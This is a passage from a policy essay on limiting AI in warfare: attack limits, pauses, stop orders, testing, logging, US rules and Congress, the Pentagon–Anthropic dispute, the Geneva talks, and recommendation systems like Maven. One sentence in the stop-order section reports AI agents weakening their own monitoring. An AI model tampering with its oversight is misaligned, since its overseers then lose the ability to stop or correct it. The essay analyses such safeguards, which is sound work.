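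The time limit matters because the commander's knowledge of the area gets old. Suppose the square is empty of civilian vessels at the start, and that one enters at random every ten hours on average. The chance that at least one enters within 30 minutes is

1 − e^(−0.05) ≈ 5%,

while over ten hours it is 63%. The limit on attacks works differently. It doesn't make a mistake less likely, but nobody can lose more than four ships to a faulty detector before a person looks at the results.

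The drones act at full speed inside the limits. They lose time only when a warship sails out of the square and they have to let it go or ask for new permission. Commanders might avoid these delays by drawing the limits too wide. For example, permission to attack anything military in a whole strait for a month would restrict the drones very little.

Limiting an autonomous weapon to certain types of target works only if its software can recognise them. To make that easier, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes allowing these weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars (*Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026). That would exclude a bus, which can be a lawful target while carrying soldiers but may be taking children home an hour later. The ICRC also proposes banning autonomous weapons that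 target people, because a machine may not recognise that a soldier is wounded or surrendering. The experts' draft report of July 2026 contained neither rule.

### Pauses before steps that nobody can undo

Software could track a launcher, move drones into position and draft the order, then wait for a person to review it. A 15-minute pause would make the 130-minute Tomahawk strike about 12% longer. The review might add no time at all, because newer Tomahawks can receive new instructions in flight and the staff could do it during the missile's 109-minute journey. That works only while the link to the missile holds. A battery with six minutes before impact doesn't have time for a 15-minute pause.

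Pauses could also interrupt escalation between two automated forces. In the invented clash where each response was 20% stronger than the last, 20 automatic responses multiplied the intensity by 38. If a person had to approve every fourth response, the intensity could multiply by only about 1.7 (1.2³) before someone reviewed it.

A rule that requires a pause has to specify what people must do during it, such as getting a new image or finding a second source, because a pause is useful only if they learn something. Deciding which steps need a pause is harder, because some look reversible only to the side taking them. A side that jams a radar can switch the jammer off, but the other side may already have fired by then.

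### Stop orders

Once an operation has begun, the damage from a fault depends on how long people take to stop it. Suppose a faulty swarm attacks a new target every 10 seconds. The staff need 60 seconds to notice, 60 to get a decision and 30 to send the order, so the swarm attacks about 15 targets before it stops. Sending the order instantly would save three targets. Letting the officer who watches the screen stop the swarm without asking anyone would save six. An armed force can therefore gain more by delegating the authority to stop than by buying a faster transmitter.

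Some faults spread too quickly for any officer to stop. If a bad update reaches one drone and the number affected doubles every 20 seconds, about 180 drones will have it after 150 seconds. An automatic cut-off that halts the swarm when it attacks more often than planned would act sooner than an officer could, but it would also sometimes halt a healthy swarm in the middle of a battle.

Jamming is the worst weakness of a stop order, because the order can't reach a drone that has lost its link. Engineers could make the drones stop by themselves unless they receive new permission every few minutes, but then an enemy could disarm them by jamming the link. The Geneva draft allows either method and doesn't specify how quickly a "timely" deactivation has to happen.

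The stop mechanism also has to be one the AI can't tamper with, since OpenAI has published two cases in which its agents weakened their own monitoring. The White House's NSPM-11 says no company or adversary may have the ability to disable an AI system on which American forces depend, so the military would need to control the mechanism itself.

### Testing after each change of model

To learn whether reviewers who are used to the old language model can catch a new one's mistakes, a force would have to test the whole chain of detectors, records, language model and human reviewers, not just the new model. It would have to run old target files through that chain, including some with known errors.

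Hegseth's 30-day window leaves time for a useful test. If a system makes no errors in 300 independent cases, testers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1%. At ten minutes a case, five experts could grade all 300 in a day and a half. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take 3,000 error-free cases, which the same five experts could grade in about two and a half weeks. Testing would delay the delivery of a model by days but cause no delay in battle.

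Building realistic cases would take much longer than grading them, though a force could reuse most of the cases. The test would have the same weaknesses as the exercises for an AI commander. The Barrier Removal Board could also waive the test unless a statute requires it.

The Geneva draft calls for a new legal review when a change has a significant effect on how a weapon identifies, selects or attacks targets. This rule is sensible for a drone's detector, but it would probably not require a review when a military replaces the model that summarises intelligence for an officer, even if the new model changed which targets the officer approved.

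### Logs

A good log would record what the reviewer saw, the sources behind it, the model and its version, how long the reviewer looked and what the reviewer decided. It has to include the model's answer, because a language model may answer the same question differently later.

The Pentagon already requires part of this when its staff use AI to write software. Under a rule that took effect on 8 September, teams must record the models, versions and main datasets they use, and a person must approve AI-made changes to functions that affect safety, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The rule covers programmers who use AI to change a targeting tool, but not officers who later use the tool to approve strikes.

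Logging takes almost no time in battle, so an officer in a hurry has little reason to object to it. But it does nothing for the first people a faulty system kills, and it can help prevent later deaths only if someone with the power to act reads the log. The Pentagon has kept its Minab investigation secret for months, and it could keep logs secret too.

### Directive 3000.09 and Congress

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last revised publicly in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack, although people often describe it as requiring a human in the loop. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Exceptions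 to this review include supervised systems that defend bases and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The directive also exempts cyber capabilities, where the incentive to drop human review is strongest.

Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, but the Pentagon does not appear to have announced one. The update may have to settle what the directive covers. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

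A defence secretary can rewrite a directive but cannot change a law without Congress. So far Congress has mostly asked for information. Earlier defence acts require the Pentagon to notify Congress of changes to the directive and to report each year on the autonomous weapons it approves. The act for fiscal 2026 created the committee on artificial general intelligence and ordered a common framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models, but contains no general requirement that a person approve each strike.

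The AI Guardrails Act, which Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed in March 2026, would go further by barring the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation, using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, or letting AI launch a nuclear weapon. It has not become law.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate panel had also approved its own rules, but these are not in force either. By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill for fiscal 2027, while the Senate's version had not moved beyond the armed services committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. In mid-November the two chambers still had to agree on a final text, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's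 future uncertain. The National Law Review notes that the same Senate bill would authorise a command for robotic and autonomous systems. Congress may therefore restrict and expand these weapons in the same act.

### The dispute over Anthropic's limits

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused two of them, fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and argued that AI is not yet reliable enough to run such weapons safely. In March 2026 Hegseth used two laws to designate the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

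The courts have split over the two designations. A federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one in August, finding that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that restrictions built into a model might make an important military operation fail. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, as arguing that Congress wrote the law against threats such as foreign sabotage, not against an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products.

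Katsas's concern makes sense as engineering. According to the majority opinion, restrictions in Claude had already stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. A commander can see and test a limit on a drone's area or flying time, but can't easily predict when a model's training will make it refuse. That is a reason to put limits in the surrounding system, where the armed force can inspect them. But it doesn't answer Anthropic's claim about reliability, which would be just as true or false if the Pentagon had built the model.

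One supplier's refusal is a weak safeguard, because the Pentagon could turn to other companies and did. Each company may also fear being the only one to keep its limits. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. Its two limits also did not cover the use of AI that mattered most in 2026. During the Iran war, Claude could sift intelligence and help to prioritise targets through Maven without breaching either limit, because people approved the strikes.

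### The talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

On 4 September 2026 the expert group agreed on elements for a possible accord, including a definition, a requirement for human judgement and control, and measures on accountability. In the discussion that followed, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria's delegate said that a few countries had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. China's delegate supported developing rules, but only if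 everyone accepted the next step.

Before the review conference in November, campaigners asked for one year to negotiate a binding agreement that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, also proposed starting negotiations. On 21 November the conference instead agreed to spend two more years working on a possible accord, without committing to make it binding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language.

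A group of countries could write a treaty without the major powers, as others did for landmines in 1997. It might make these weapons less respectable, but it wouldn't bind the most advanced militaries. Even if the major powers all signed, a treaty would do little to resolve the stag hunt unless each could check that the others were complying. Inspectors could count drones, but they might not be able to tell which ones need human permission to attack, because the only difference may be in the software.

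### Human control of nuclear decisions

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The next month Biden signed a defence act that made it American policy not to let AI weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders.

The two leaders could agree partly because neither country gave up any speed it wanted. Their statement is not a treaty and has no inspections. It covers the decision but not the AI summaries that may shape it. If it were extended to warning systems, it could require any AI summary of an alarm to show which sensors have confirmed the alarm and which have not. That information would take seconds to read, and each country would have a reason to adopt the rule even if the other did not.

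### Software that only recommends

Most of these rules do not cover the systems that have sped up war the most. The GGE on LAWS draft covers weapons that identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator", and Directive 3000.09 defines autonomous weapons similarly. Maven falls outside both definitions when it recommends a target and an officer approves it, however quickly.

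The law of war still applies to the strike, but a court would examine a particular attack, probably years later. It wouldn't tell a headquarters in advance how many recommendations an officer may handle in an hour.

The Geneva draft asks states to reduce automation bias in autonomous weapons. People show that bias when they review a machine's advice, so the measure would be most useful for the systems that the definition leaves out. This gap in the definition also gives militaries a reason to keep someone pressing the button. A system that fires by itself needs a senior review, but one that sends an officer 1,000 targets an hour does not, even though the two might hit nearly the same places.

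A rule about final approval also doesn't cover the summaries and rankings that come before it. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* argues that the Pentagon's adoption of commercial language models shifts authority over decisions in war, because AI increasingly filters the information people act on.

A rule could classify targeting systems by how well people review their output instead of by whether a reviewer is present. For example, the Pentagon could treat a system as autonomous if its users catch fewer than half of the errors that testers plant in their queue. The system would then need the same senior approval as a weapon that fires by itself. Commanders would dispute the threshold, and some would make the planted errors too easy to catch. But the United States could write such a rule into the overdue update of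 Directive 3000.09 without waiting for China, Russia or the talks in Geneva.
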